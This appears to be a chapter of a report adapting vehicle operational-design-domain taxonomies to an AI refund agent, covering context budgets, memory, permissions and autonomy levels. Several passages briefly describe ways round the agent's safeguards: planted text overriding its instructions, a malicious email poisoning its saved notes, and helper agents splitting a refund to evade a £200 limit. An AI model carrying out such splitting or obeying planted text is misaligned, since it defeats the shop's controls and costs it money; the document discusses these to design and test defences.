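A shop can use scripted tests, like those for road traffic, to check how its agent handles a customer who changes her mind halfway through or a job that starts at two in the morning. An attacker who learns the script will try something else, so the shop also needs people who keep looking for new attacks. It should rerun known attacks whenever it changes the agent's model or tools.

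## The agent itself, its task and its permissions

In the refund example, two of the fourteen items still have no heading, namely the agent's memory and its £200 refund limit. Both belong more to the agent than to its surroundings. Vehicles raise a similar difficulty, because a car's speed and the condition of its brakes affect where it can drive safely.

### The vehicle as one of its own dynamic elements

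BSI and ISO both list the subject vehicle under dynamic elements, alongside traffic. BSI makes the vehicle's speed an attribute of the ODD. A developer may add fixed routes and the manoeuvres the vehicle can perform, such as changing lanes or turning right. These can help describe what the vehicle can still do after a fault.

The sorting procedure gives the same answer, since the vehicle can leave its place during a trip. But this entry describes what the vehicle does, unlike the traffic entries, which describe what it may meet. It is also easy to overlook. For example, the Capri project's written ODD for its park trial gives no speed. BSI requires the system to monitor "itself and the ODD attributes", which suggests that the vehicle's own health is not one of those attributes.

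National delegations have argued at the United Nations about whether the operational design domain (ODD) covers only the vehicle's external environment. According to the working-group notes in Law Insider's *Operational Design Domain (ODD) definition*, China proposed a footnote restricting it in this way. The UK objected that the maximum speed is part of the ODD but isn't external. The Netherlands agreed, citing a lane-keeping system that may drive only in a single lane. SAE International sided with China, although its own definition doesn't use the word "external".

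The British objection seems right about how developers write ODDs, but it doesn't show that the ODD is the best place for a vehicle's own limits. DGITM (2022), part of the French transport ministry, found that approaches differ on whether to include traffic rules and vehicle behaviour in the ODD. *Setting AI in context* (2022) mentions a proposal that includes internal system capabilities.

### Operational design conditions

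China also wanted to introduce a broader term, "operational design conditions", because the ODD left out the state of the driver, according to the US representative at United Nations talks in 2020 on WP.29's *Common Functional Performance Requirements for Automated Driving Systems and ADS-Equipped Vehicles*. A draft Chinese guide to approving automated vehicles, *智能网联汽车生产企业及产品准入管理指南（试行）*, defines these conditions as the ODD plus the state of the vehicle, driver and passengers, and anything else necessary. *The Design of Operational Design Condition for Automated Driving System* (Sun, Wu and colleagues, 2024) argues that the new concept could replace the ODD, since a vehicle's internal status also determines whether it can operate safely.

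Annex A of ISO's 2023 standard covers the idea, but the annex is informative, meaning that it sets no requirements. Its title includes the phrase "including vehicle internal aspects to the ODD", but a note in the main text refers readers to it for factors "apart from the ODD". ISO therefore seems undecided about whether the vehicle's internal state is part of the ODD or separate from it.

Chinese national standards go further. *Intelligent and connected vehicle* (2024) allows an automated driving system to start only when its operational design conditions hold, and requires it to keep checking whether it has failed. The State Administration for Market Regulation's *Intelligent and connected vehicles* (2025) requires developers to mark each condition "allowed" or "not allowed", and the system must be able to identify every listed condition continuously.

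The requirement to identify conditions continuously would be useful for software agents. It would allow a condition such as "the agent has room for fewer than 10,000 more tokens" (a token is a word or part of a word), because the harness can count tokens, but would exclude "the agent is confused", which the harness can't measure.

It also suggests a way to divide up the agent's internals. The document can open with a fixed description of everything about the agent that stays the same throughout a case, much as a vehicle's ODD names the vehicle. Anything that changes during a case needs a limit the harness can check. If *e* stands for the surroundings and *s* for the agent's internal state, an ODD for one fixed agent is a set of permitted values of *e*, while operational design conditions are a set of permitted pairs (*e*, *s*).

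### What can change inside the agent

| Internal condition | How it can change during a refund | Where to record it |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | The harness switches to another model | Fixed description, listing every model the harness may use |
| Harness | Somebody updates it, or it revises its own rules | Fixed description, with a version number |
| Tools | The harness loads or withdraws one | Fixed description for the list of tools, scenery for the services behind them |
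| Remaining context | Every message and tool result uses some up | Operational design condition, with a minimum |
| Helper agents | The agent starts one to read a long attachment | Operational design condition, with a maximum number and a list of permissions |
| Memory | The agent adds or revises a note | Operational design condition, with checks on its source and age |

The model version can be harder to record than it looks, because one agent may use several models. Guo and colleagues describe harnesses that send planning, tool use and checking to models that differ in their abilities and in how much text they can take in. If the shop tested refunds only with the strongest model, its results may not cover cases where the harness sends the final check to a cheaper one.

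The harness deserves as much attention as the model. In *Engineering and Governing the Agent Harness* (2026), Liu recalls an early demonstration in which GPT-3.5 solved 48.1% of the tasks in a programming benchmark in one attempt and 95.1% when software let it work in a loop, better than the newer GPT-4 did in one attempt. GPT-3.5 is long out of date and short programming exercises are unlike refunds, so the size of the gain is weak evidence about current agents. But Liu also cites WildClawBench, a newer benchmark that keeps the tasks and files the same, and reports that results on a task can differ when the harness changes. Liu concludes that institutions should evaluate the model and harness as a pair.

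That is a good reason to name the harness in the document, but not to list it among the surroundings. The shop chooses its harness but has to accept the courier's website as it is. Updating the harness produces a different agent, so the engineers need to find out again which surroundings that agent can handle.

Tools belong partly to the agent and partly to its surroundings. A vehicle's camera is part of the vehicle, while the traffic light it detects is scenery. Similarly, an agent's ability to call a payments interface is part of its design, but the interface itself is a resource that can break or change while the agent's list of tools stays the same.

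Remaining context is more like fuel. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, known as its context window. Suppose the window holds *W* tokens, the instructions and tool descriptions take up *b*, each step adds *k*, and the shop wants to keep *r* in reserve so that the agent can always write a handover note for staff. The number of steps available is

*n* = (*W* − *b* − *r*) / *k*

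If *W* is 128,000, *b* is 18,000, *r* is 10,000 and *k* is 4,000 (all invented values), the agent has 25 steps. Opening an attachment of 60,000 tokens reduces that to 10. Whether the attachment is too long therefore depends on how much context the agent has already used, and separate lists for surroundings and internal state cannot express this limit. The ODD needs a conditional entry, like the one that lowers a vehicle's permitted speed in rain.

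The reserve for the handover note follows a principle also used for remotely driven vehicles. *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* limits the ODD to conditions in which the vehicle can still reach a safe state by itself if it loses its connection.

Many harnesses make room by compaction, which replaces older text with a shorter version. This postpones the problem, but the shorter version might omit the customer's remark that she has already received half the money. Liu warns that compaction can also make an agent's record hard to audit when only the vendor knows how compaction works. The shop could keep amounts, approvals and corrections in a separate record that compaction doesn't alter.

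Helper agents extend what the agent can do. Liu lists delegation as a risk because a helper may have access that the main agent lacks. Equal access can also be a problem. If the refund agent and its helper each have a £200 limit, they could send a £350 refund as two payments of £175 without either exceeding its limit.

Memory is the hardest item to classify. It often consists of files, which have addresses, so the sorting procedure would classify it as scenery. Liu defines the environment as the files, databases and other things an agent works on, and treats memory as part of the harness, but a file of saved notes fits both descriptions. The nearest equivalent in a vehicle is its stored map, which belongs to the vehicle even though it depicts the road.

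Treating memory as internal makes sense because it affects how the agent interprets everything else. In the GitLab experiment by El Hattami and colleagues, for instance, agents with outdated notes often did worse than agents with none. However, engineers should ask who can write to memory, as they should for every other resource. An outsider with no access to the notes can still influence them if the agent summarises a malicious email and saves the summary.

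### Different tasks on the same database

An automated vehicle's task is always driving, so the ODD can leave it unstated. A software agent may do quite different kinds of work with the same resources. For example, the refund agent may look up the kettle order or refund it.

| What happens | During a lookup | During a refund |
|---|---|---|
| The interface takes 20 seconds | The customer waits | A retry may pay her twice |
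| A member of staff changes the record after the agent reads it | The answer may be out of date | The agent may repeat a refund that staff have already made |
| The agent stops halfway | There is nothing to repair | The money and the record may disagree |

Suppose testing shows that lookups work with delays of up to 30 seconds and refunds with delays of up to five seconds. A single limit of 30 seconds would allow unsafe refunds, while a limit of five seconds would stop the agent from answering harmless questions on sale days. If *D*<sub>lookup</sub> and *D*<sub>refund</sub> are the sets of surroundings in which lookups and refunds are safe, a single ODD that is safe for both tasks must lie within their overlap, *D*<sub>lookup</sub> ∩ *D*<sub>refund</sub>. As an agent takes on more tasks, the overlap can only stay the same or shrink.

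Developers could handle this with the conditional entries that BSI already permits. An entry could allow delays of up to five seconds if the task is a refund and up to 30 if it is a lookup. That works, but the task still needs a heading. It isn't scenery or an actor, and ISO's catch-all wording covers only conditions of the environment. It doesn't fit under the agent's internals either. Guo and colleagues write that the goal and the environment shape a particular run but are not components of the agent.

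Another option is to leave the task to the test scenarios, as ISO does with a vehicle's desired behaviour. This can work for a tester but not for the harness, which must identify the applicable limit before it can check whether the agent is still within its ODD. The task can also change mid-conversation, such as when a customer who asked where her kettle is decides she wants a refund.

Vehicles can have more than one task. *Operational Design Domain* (Hedhli and Jouve, 2022), written for the French research project PRISSMA, includes whether a vehicle carries people or goods, and *Toward an Agricultural Operational Design Domain* adds a process layer for the work of farm machines. But a farm machine has a fairly short list of jobs, while a general-purpose agent may receive requests nobody anticipated. Its developers can't test every possible task, so they may have to group tasks by the worst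 change each could make: no change, a change the agent can undo, or one it can't.

### Able to act and permitted to act

The word "allowed" has two meanings that are easy to confuse. In the Chinese standard, an allowed road type is one where the system can carry on driving. When a shop allows its agent to make a refund, it gives the agent permission. The refund agent may be able to send £250 without having permission to do so. It may also have permission to send £60 but be unable to do it safely because the payments interface is too slow.

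The agent should also respond to the two differently. Slow payments take it outside its ODD, so it should stop and use its fallback. A £250 request is an ordinary event that the shop designed the agent to handle by asking the supervisor.

The best argument for giving permissions their own category is that an agent can access far more than it is allowed to use. For example, an account that can open one customer's order can often open every customer's. At least one proposal for language-model agents makes governance a separate dimension.

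On roads too, a vehicle can physically reach places it is not permitted to use. Hedhli and Jouve define a traffic lane as one where the vehicle could physically travel, and they record separately whether it is allowed to do so. They include this permission when describing actual roads and test scenarios but not the ODD, because it is too specific to describe a system's capability.

### Is the £200 limit a road sign?

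One argument for keeping the three headings is that they already cover permissions. BSI puts speed limits, regulatory signs, bus lanes and school zones under scenery. If the description of a place can include the rules that apply there, the description of a resource could include the rules that apply to it.

This reply works for many permissions. If a folder is read-only for everyone, or a page is open only to staff, the restriction belongs to the resource, and an engineer can look it up in advance.

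It works less well for the £200 limit. A speed limit depends mainly on location, and could be written as *v*(*x*). Whether the agent may send a refund depends on who is asking, which action the agent proposes, the amount, and what it has already paid on the case. The agent may not send £250 at the customer's request alone, but it may if the supervisor approves the payment, even though the database, the payments interface and the refund policy are the same in both cases.

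Some road rules also depend on the type of vehicle. Lorries often have lower speed limits than cars, and only certain vehicles may use a bus lane. But a lorry remains a lorry for the whole trip, so its developer can work out in advance which rules apply. The refund agent deals with both the customer and the supervisor within a single case, so the rules that apply can change partway through. Its refund limit must also take account of earlier payments, unlike a speed limit, which doesn't depend on past driving. Otherwise, the agent could send £150 repeatedly.

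The £200 limit is more like a vehicle's own maximum speed than a speed limit on a sign. The road authority sets the limit for the road, and the developer decides how fast the vehicle may go, even where the sign permits more. BSI lists the road's limit under scenery and the vehicle's speed under dynamic elements. The shop sets the £200 limit for its own agent, and supervisors can send larger amounts through the same payments interface.

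Restrictions such as geofencing, which confines a vehicle to a chosen area, are awkward to classify. Hedhli and Jouve list geofencing under scenery but comment that they regard it only as a capability of the vehicle.

The shop could write its £200 limit into the model's instructions, have the harness block larger payments, or have the payments service reject them from the agent's account. A limit in the payments service would look like scenery, much as a low bridge stops tall lorries, while the instructions are clearly part of the agent. It would be odd for the same rule to change headings whenever an engineer moved the check. A separate entry for permissions avoids this and can state where the check takes place. Relying on the instructions alone is the weakest choice, since the model may misread them or planted text may override them.

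### Autonomy as a design decision

The refund limit also determines how much the agent does on its own. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng et al., 2025) defines autonomy as the extent to which an agent is designed to operate without user involvement. It argues that developers can choose this separately from the agent's capability and its operational environment. A very capable agent still has low autonomy if it must consult its user before every action.

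The five levels correspond to roles for the user. An operator makes the plans and calls on the agent for help. A collaborator shares the planning and the work, and can take over at any time. A consultant gives advice and preferences while the agent leads. An approver steps in only when the agent is stuck or proposes something consequential. An observer can watch and switch the agent off, but can't redirect it.

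Feng and colleagues also distinguish autonomy from agency, which depends partly on an agent's tools. An agent that can use only a calculator has little agency, but it has high autonomy if it runs all day without supervision.

This supports keeping the refund limit out of the list of surroundings. If the shop raised the limit from £200 to £500, the agent would act alone more often, although neither its abilities nor its surroundings had changed. An engineer who had listed the limit as scenery would mistake this management decision for a change in the environment.

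However, the framework doesn't fit the refund agent exactly. Feng and colleagues define the user as whoever makes the initial request, which here is the customer, but the supervisor approves refunds above £200. The agent is fairly independent of the customer, who can't approve her own refund, but it has to ask the supervisor's permission for these larger ones. The shop would need to describe the agent's autonomy separately for each person.

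Even when autonomy is chosen separately, the right choice can vary with the setting, and Feng and colleagues accept that capability and environment can influence autonomy. The shop might reasonably lower the limit to £50 on sale days, when delays make mistakes more likely. That rule would link an entry about the surroundings to an entry about permissions, and it is easier to check if the two are separate.

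"Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents" proposes certificates stating the highest level of autonomy at which an agent may operate. An outside body would issue each certificate for a particular combination of model, prompts, tools and environment, and a change to any of these could invalidate it. For example, an agent that gains a tool for altering a database may need approval in situations that never arose before. A document that sets out an agent's operational design domain (ODD) therefore has to describe the agent too, even if the agent isn't part of the ODD. A buyer can make little use of a list of safe surroundings without knowing which agent the developer tested in them.

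Their suggested test is less convincing. An evaluator would first run the agent without help, then add approvals, advice and closer involvement until the agent reached a chosen success rate. An agent that succeeded alone would receive the highest level. But this measures how much help an agent needs, which depends largely on its capability, and a developer may have designed a capable agent to ask for approval anyway. For the shop, the test would be more useful for deciding the refund limit than for finding out how much autonomy the agent has.

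### Classifying memory and the refund limit

| Item | Heading | What to record |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's memory | None of the three; an operational design condition | Who or what can influence the notes, how old they may be, and when the agent must check them against the original record |
| The agent's £200 refund limit | None of the three; a permission | Who can approve more, whether the limit covers the whole case, and where the check takes place |

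The agent's memory and payment limit fit poorly under dynamic elements, even though the standards already put the subject vehicle there. Testers handle dynamic elements by scripting what other parties do, and a script for the customer won't reveal whether the agent's notes are out of date. To test memory, the engineers should run the same case with no notes, correct notes, old notes and notes that contain planted text. To test the limit, they should request £199, £200 and £201, then try several smaller payments on one order, with and without a helper agent.

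## Other top-level categories proposed for operating domains

The refund agent's task, memory and £200 limit all fit badly under ISO's three headings. Researchers and road agencies have proposed other top-level categories, some of which would cover these items. Most of the proposals concern vehicles, and they differ from ISO's mainly in splitting its headings into smaller ones.

### Six categories instead of three

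In 2018 the US road safety agency, NHTSA, drew up what Shakeri calls a preliminary set of attributes in six main categories. The German research project PEGASUS developed a six-layer model for describing motorway test scenarios. Scholtes, Westhofen and colleagues extended it to cities in *6-Layer Model for a Structured Description and Categorization of Urban Traffic*. Mendiboure and colleagues compared existing ODD taxonomies and merged them into six categories, according to *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability*.

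| ISO heading | NHTSA | Six-layer model | Mendiboure and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scenery | Physical infrastructure; zones; signs (under "objects") | Road network and traffic guidance; roadside structures; temporary modifications of both | Physical infrastructure; scenery |
| Environmental conditions | Environmental conditions; connectivity | Environmental conditions; digital information | Environmental conditions; digital infrastructure |
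| Dynamic elements | Road users and obstacles (under "objects"); traffic conditions (under "operational constraints") | Dynamic objects | Traffic conditions; vehicle capabilities |

The match is approximate, especially in the last column, where it is based only on the categories' names. Ice on the road, for instance, is scenery in BSI's taxonomy but an environmental condition in NHTSA's and in the six-layer model.

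All three schemes move radio links out of the category that includes rain. This makes sense on roads, because engineers test a radio link quite differently from how they test a camera in fog. Scholtes and colleagues also point out that a vehicle needs special hardware to receive digital messages.

A category called "digital information" would be almost useless for a software agent, though. Nearly everything the refund agent deals with is digital, apart from the customer and the supervisor, so most of the fourteen items would fall into it.

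NHTSA's "operational constraints" may be more helpful. This category includes both speed limits and traffic conditions, so it could take the payments interface's rate limit and the sale-day load, which were hard to place under the three headings. It also covers how fast the vehicle may go relative to the posted limit, so the agent's own £200 limit could perhaps go there too. An engineer would then find everything that restricts the agent in one place, but would have to establish each entry differently, by looking up the rate limit, measuring the load and asking a manager about the £200 limit.

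NHTSA's categories also overlap. Roadworks appear under operational constraints because they alter the traffic, under objects because of their signs, under zones, and under connectivity as alerts. NHTSA meant its scheme to be descriptive and accepted that other groupings were possible. An engineer who filled it in as a form could still write conflicting rules for work zones and construction traffic.

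### Separating a message from what it reports

Scholtes and colleagues let different properties of one thing go in different layers. A traffic light is part of the road network, but its colour counts as digital information because the light's controller encodes it digitally, even if the light doesn't communicate with vehicles. This is close to the split that Ulbrich and colleagues rejected. Such a split would suit the refund agent's order database, whose contents change constantly but whose address rarely does.

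The distinction between an event and a message about it is even more useful. A traffic jam belongs with the dynamic objects, but a radio message about it belongs in the digital layer. Scholtes and colleagues stress that testers need both entries when the message is wrong.

A refund agent depends on such messages even more than a car does, because it can't go and look for the parcel. Suppose that of 1,000 parcels the courier marks as delivered, five never arrived. All five customers complain, and so do five others whose neighbours took in their parcels. The tracking page is right 99.5% of the time overall but wrong in half of the cases that reach the agent. An ODD that lists only the tracking website and the date of its last test would miss this. The ODD also needs an entry for how often the page is wrong about disputed parcels, which the shop probably has to estimate from old complaints.

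Layers also help testers leave out parts of the environment that a test doesn't need. A function that plans a car's movements needs the road network and the other traffic, but a tester can run it without buildings or weather, which can greatly affect a camera. The shop could test the agent's decisions on a copy of its systems with no delays, then add delays and see what changes. If the agent fails only in the second test, the engineers know to examine how it handles delays.

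Some boundaries between layers are hard to apply. A tree is a roadside structure while it stands, a dynamic object while it falls, and a temporary modification once it lies across the road. Scholtes and colleagues looked for a definition of "temporary" and found that German rules for roadworks, road markings and buildings used thresholds ranging from a day to 180 days. They recommend deciding case by case. Even that may be difficult for websites, because when the courier's tracking page changes, the shop can't tell whether the change is a week's experiment or a permanent redesign.

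The model also excludes goals, values and norms, because Scholtes and colleagues wanted to describe only what an observer could see. They can include a stop sign without explaining it because traffic law already defines its meaning. No such law defines the refund agent's £200 limit, and the model has no layer for the limit or the agent's task.

### A category for the work

A farm machine drives to do some other job, and that job changes the field. *Toward an Agricultural Operational Design Domain*, by Felske and colleagues, therefore widens the scenery heading into an "operational context" with two parts, scenery and process. The process part describes how the work is expected to change the surroundings.

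Each expected change has a starting value, a trigger and an end value. For example, the height of a standing crop goes from 70 cm to 20 cm when the cutter bar reaches it. The same notation works for the kettle refund.

| Attribute | Starting value | Trigger | End value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crop height | 70 cm | The cutter bar reaches the crop | 20 cm |
| Money returned to the customer | £0 | The payments interface accepts the refund | £60 |
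| Refund shown in the order record | £0 | The agent updates the record | £60 |

Writing the two refund changes separately reveals the dangerous state between them, in which the refund is paid but not recorded. The shop can now name that state in the ODD and require the agent or a member of staff to resolve it before the case closes. A label that only marks the database as writable would not show the need for this rule.

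This works because a refund, like a harvest, has a known result. When a general-purpose agent is asked to tidy a shared folder, nobody can write down the end value in advance. A developer could at most list changes that must not happen, such as deleting the only copy of a file.

Felske and colleagues also draw an unusual line between scenery and environment. They count as scenery whatever people can alter with a finite amount of effort, while the weather is beyond anyone's reasonable effort. The refund policy is then scenery for the shop, since a manager can rewrite it in an afternoon. The courier's website is more like the weather, because the shop can't change it. This seems a better guide to testing than judging the website by its fixed address, but it makes the category depend on who is writing the ODD, since the courier would classify its own website as scenery.

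Their environment category includes dust that the machine itself raises. A developer could likewise list load as an environmental condition even though the refund agent's retries add to it. (Dust is hard to place even on a farm. In one of Felske and colleagues' test scenarios, they assign it to the layer for objects instead.)

The process category describes what the work changes, but not which work the agent is for. *Generalizability of Large Language Model-Based Agents* (2025), a survey of how well agents perform outside the settings they were built for, recommends stating an agent's scope as a path through a hierarchy of domains and tasks. One of its examples goes from the household domain to object manipulation to indoor work. The refund agent's path might go from retail to customer service to refunds.

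A path like this would stop a developer from claiming success at "customer service" after testing only refunds. It wouldn't replace an ODD, however, because two agents with the same path could tolerate very different delays.

Another way to handle several tasks is to write several domains. *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* summarises work by Koopman and colleagues, who divide a vehicle's ODD into small pieces called micro-ODDs. One might cover long stretches at 50 km/h on a dry road, and another might cover icy roads, where the vehicle drives more slowly and carefully. The shop could likewise write one small domain for lookups and another for refunds, each with its own limit on delays, and would then not need a task heading. But engineers would have to update the entry for the order database in both places, and an agent with fifty tasks would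 need fifty documents or some way to share entries between them.

### Capabilities of vehicles and crews

Mendiboure and colleagues' category for vehicle capabilities could hold the refund agent's memory and remaining context. This category conflicts with Shakeri's definition of an ODD as part of the vehicle's physical surroundings. But Shakeri's own example, for a vehicle restricted to motorways without pedestrians, includes a top speed of 60 km/h, which is a fact about the vehicle. Since even Shakeri mixes facts about the vehicle with facts about its surroundings, engineers will probably keep doing so. A labelled category at least shows them where they have done it, much as operational design conditions do.

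*Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* describes an "operational envelope" that Rødseth and colleagues proposed for ships. It starts from the ODD and adds fallbacks and the capabilities of the human operators.

This would help with the supervisor, whom BSI's rule for dispatchers doesn't cover. Suppose she can review 20 large refunds an hour, and on a sale day the agent sends her 60. She is on duty and the software is working, but the agent's fallback of asking her has failed. An entry for how many cases she can handle would reveal a problem that an entry for her working hours would miss.

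### Categories for finding hazards

Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, extended the ODD from vehicles to AI systems in general. Khlaaf argues that general-purpose models have so many possible uses that nobody can assess their safety without first narrowing the use. Aviation regulators similarly approve a particular aircraft design rather than aircraft in general. Khlaaf therefore asks for a separate risk assessment for each application, organised under five categories.

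| Category | What it covers | Example from the refund agent |
|---|---|---|
| Application or domain | The field of use, such as law, finance or health | Commerce |
| Users or agents | People who use, build, supervise or are affected by the system | The customer and the supervisor |
| Vector | The part of the system or its interfaces through which harm arises or spreads | The payments interface |
| Protected characteristics | Traits such as age, disability, language and race | A customer writing in her second language |
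| Assets | What an organisation could lose, such as money, data or equipment | The shop's money and its order records |

An assessor using Khlaaf's five categories fills in all five for each hazard, like the columns of a form. They are not headings in ISO's sense, because an engineer using ISO's taxonomy puts each item under only one heading.

One of Khlaaf's entries concerns software that classifies skin lesions. The hazard is that the training data doesn't properly represent some groups, and the trigger is a patient whose skin isn't white. The assessor enters human health as the application, the end user as the person involved, training data as the vector, race as the protected characteristic and data as the asset. The possible effect is that the software misses a cancer or calls it benign.

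Data appears twice in that entry, as a vector and as an asset. Khlaaf acknowledges such overlaps and advises reading each subcategory in light of its parent category. The overlap does no harm here, because the training data is both how the error got in and the thing that is defective. An assessor who noticed only one of these would have a less complete description.

The refund agent's risk of paying twice fits the same form. The application is commerce, the person is the customer, the vector is the payments interface, the asset is money, and no protected characteristic applies. The trigger is a retry after a lost confirmation.

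Filling in the fourth column can also reveal hazards that the road headings would not suggest. For example, a customer writing in her second language might say that her kettle "is not coming", meaning that it hasn't arrived, and the agent might read this as a request to cancel the delivery. The closest entry in BSI's taxonomy is vulnerable road users, which lists types of people on the road but does not cover how well the system understands them.

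The form doesn't show whether a particular case is inside the domain. The entry for skin lesions identifies a danger, but not which patients the software can handle or how a clinic would check. Assessors have to set those limits in the next stage, when they rate each hazard by its probability and severity, choose measures to reduce it, and turn the measures into safety requirements. They then rate the hazards again and repeat the process. A shop might get a five-second limit on payments from this assessment, but not from the five categories.

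The list also has no obvious place for latency, load or time of day, which affect many parts of a system at once. Khlaaf invites users to add categories, and a team that adopts the scheme should probably add one for these first.

### A domain without headings

*Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (Christensen, Köster and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that decides membership in the ODD without top-level categories. The method derives the ODD directly from records of past operation. The researchers, who work at the German Aerospace Center, tested it on artificial data and on a case from aviation.

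Each set of conditions is a point *x*, with one coordinate for each measured quantity. Every past case that belongs in the domain gets a score *α<sub>i</sub>*(*x*), which is 1 when the new conditions match that case exactly and falls towards 0 as they become less alike. The method combines the scores as follows:

*α*(*x*) = 1 − (1 − *α*<sub>1</sub>(*x*))(1 − *α*<sub>2</sub>(*x*)) … (1 − *α<sub>N</sub>*(*x*))

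The conditions are inside the ODD if *α*(*x*) reaches a threshold *ζ*. Suppose the refund agent faces a delay and a load close to those of two earlier refunds, which give scores of 0.6 and 0.5, and every other refund is too different to count. Then *α*(*x*) is 1 − 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8, which is above a threshold of 0.75, so the agent may go ahead.

Developers decide how often they are willing to wrongly exclude acceptable conditions, then use held-back cases to set the threshold. Any case known to lie outside the domain must score below a second, lower limit. If one scores too high, the method narrows the influence of the nearest past cases until it scores below that limit.

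This handles dependencies between conditions well, because the boundary can follow the shape of the data. For instance, it could exclude the combination of long delays and heavy load but permit either one alone. Christensen and colleagues give the dependence of landing speed on weather and visibility as an example of a relationship that experts find hard to write down in advance.

But every coordinate has to be a continuous quantity, such as delay, load or remaining tokens, which excludes the wording of a refund policy. An attachment with planted instructions could have the same length as a harmless one and arrive under the same load, so the two would get the same score.

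The method also can't include conditions that nobody recorded. If the shop's logs don't show whether the nightly accounting job was running, the job won't affect the boundary, even if it has spoiled many refunds. A shop could reasonably use top-level headings to choose what to measure, then use the data to set the limits.

### Certified conditions and a separate grant of autonomy

Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required*, wrote their scheme specifically for agents built on language models. They begin with the set *W* of all world states the agent could reach while in use. The ODD is the part of that set in which somebody has certified the agent to act:

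*W*<sub>ODD</sub> ⊆ *W*

Bensalem and colleagues describe these states along five dimensions. The physical, perceptual and contextual dimensions follow earlier work on ODDs. They add the other two, governance and social or normative context, to cover the institutions in which an agent works. In their example, a caregiver asks a robot in a care setting to visit three rooms before three o'clock, check on the residents and bring water if they need it.

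The robot's system has to decide whether each part of the plan falls inside the ODD. Staff are carrying out a clinical procedure in Room 15, so the system blocks that visit and notifies the caregiver. The corridor to Room 12 is badly lit but still inside the ODD if the robot stays below a set speed.

An agent inside its ODD may still have more or less freedom depending on conditions. Bensalem and colleagues call this freedom the autonomy envelope and write it as

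*E*(*ŵ*) = (*L*, *Π*, *H*)

where *ŵ* is the system's estimate of the current state of the world, *L* is the level of autonomy, *Π* is the set of actions and tools the agent may use, and *H* is how long it may continue before a checkpoint.

A robot has a body and sensors that the refund agent lacks, so some of the dimensions need a new reading before they fit.

| Part of the scheme | For the robot | For the refund agent |
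|---|---|---|
| Physical | Layout, obstacles and movement | Order database, courier's website and payments interface |
| Perceptual | Working sensors and visibility | Latency, and whether lookups return a usable result |
| Contextual | Time of day, occupancy and access restrictions | Sale-day load, rate limit and nightly accounting job |
| Governance | Authorisation rules and policy zones | Refund policy and the need for a supervisor |
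| Social or normative | Restricted roles and privacy | The customer's role, and who may see her messages |
| Autonomy envelope | Level, actions, tools and horizon | The £200 limit |

"Physical" is a poor name for a database, but the row has a clear purpose if it covers the state of the things the agent acts on. The perceptual row improves on the three headings. A slow or garbled lookup affects the information the agent receives, as fog affects a camera's image, and an engineer can test both by degrading the input.

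Three of the fourteen items still have no clear place: the agent's memory, the outsider's text and the courier's AI agent. Bensalem and colleagues recognise part of this problem. They limit the scheme to single agents because it does not check messages between agents. They think an extension would have to trace each instruction back through the agents to a verified human principal. That would suit the courier's agent, whose messages should never count as instructions from the shop.

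The £200 limit has its own entry in the envelope and can still change with conditions. A shop might fill in the envelope like this (the values are invented).

| Conditions | Payments without approval | Permitted actions | Steps before a checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary day | Up to £200 | Look up, pay, update records | 25 |
| Sale day with slow payments | Up to £50 | Look up, pay, update records | 10 |
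| Payments interface down | None | Look up, hand over to staff | 5 |

Bensalem and colleagues require changes to the envelope to be conservative, so worsening conditions may reduce the agent's freedom but not extend it. They also want the decision about the ODD to be deterministic, so that the same estimate of the world always produces the same answer and an auditor can check it later. For the shop, this is a reason to put the decision in the harness's code instead of asking a language model whether conditions seem acceptable.

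Governance is harder to accept as part of the ODD. Bensalem and colleagues include it because a robot may be physically able to cross a busy hospital corridor at an hour when the hospital forbids it. The equivalent for the shop might be orders placed through another company's marketplace, where the shop's agent has no authority to pay refunds. But most policy questions, like the request for £250, are part of the refund agent's normal work. A developer would have to use the governance dimension only to define the settings where the agent may work, and leave individual requests to the policy.

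The boundaries between the dimensions are also unclear. The closure of Room 15 is contextual because it is an access restriction, but it could equally be a policy zone under governance or a matter of the resident's privacy under the social dimension. Bensalem and colleagues say that the dimensions may interact, but they assume an assessor can certify each one independently. The badly lit corridor shows why that is risky, since the robot is allowed to use it only at low speed. The scheme handles this by attaching the speed limit to the decision.

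Bensalem and colleagues argue more broadly that different checks become possible at different times. A system can compare a plan with the user's instructions and the rules before it observes anything. It can check the ODD only after observing the world, and it can check for collisions only while the robot is moving. They conclude that a single safety filter can't perform all three checks.

This sequence doesn't fit a refund neatly. The agent can't plan much before it has read the order record, and the customer may change her request halfway through. The system can send a plan back for revision when conditions change, so the shop could repeat the first two checks before every tool call. The third check has no close equivalent, because software can't correct a payment partway through as it can a continuous movement. Bensalem and colleagues offer an argument and a worked illustration but no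 trial on a real agent, so it's unclear how much overhead the extra checks would add or how many problems they would catch.

### The schemes on the four tests

The table shows how well each scheme would sort a software agent's operating conditions, although most of the schemes were designed for other purposes. It leaves out Christensen and colleagues' method because that method has no categories.

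| Scheme | Exclusive | Complete | Stable | Informative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NHTSA | Weak: roadworks appear in four categories | Partly: no place for memory or the task | Mostly | Partly: constraints need several kinds of check |
| Scholtes and colleagues | Mostly, for properties rather than whole things | No: omits rules and goals | Partly: a falling tree changes layers | Yes: testers can add or remove layers |
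| Mendiboure and colleagues | Doubtful: physical infrastructure is also scenery | Partly: adds capabilities but not permissions | Probably | Partly: separates the vehicle from its surroundings |
| Felske and colleagues | Mostly | Partly: adds the work but not permissions | Yes, with planned changes written down | Yes, for work with a known result |
| Khlaaf | No, by design | No: nothing for delay or load | Yes, within one hazard entry | Yes for finding hazards, no for setting limits |
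| Bensalem and colleagues | Weak: one closed room fits three dimensions | Mostly: omits memory and other agents | Mostly | Yes, especially for permissions |

Overlap between categories causes more trouble in some of these schemes than in others. In Khlaaf's form, two columns that mention data describe different aspects of the same hazard, so nobody has to choose between them. In a list of limits, overlapping entries can conflict. If the shop required the supervisor's approval above £200 under governance, but above £50 on sale days in the autonomy envelope, the harness would need a rule for which entry applies.

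## Other ways of dividing an agent's surroundings

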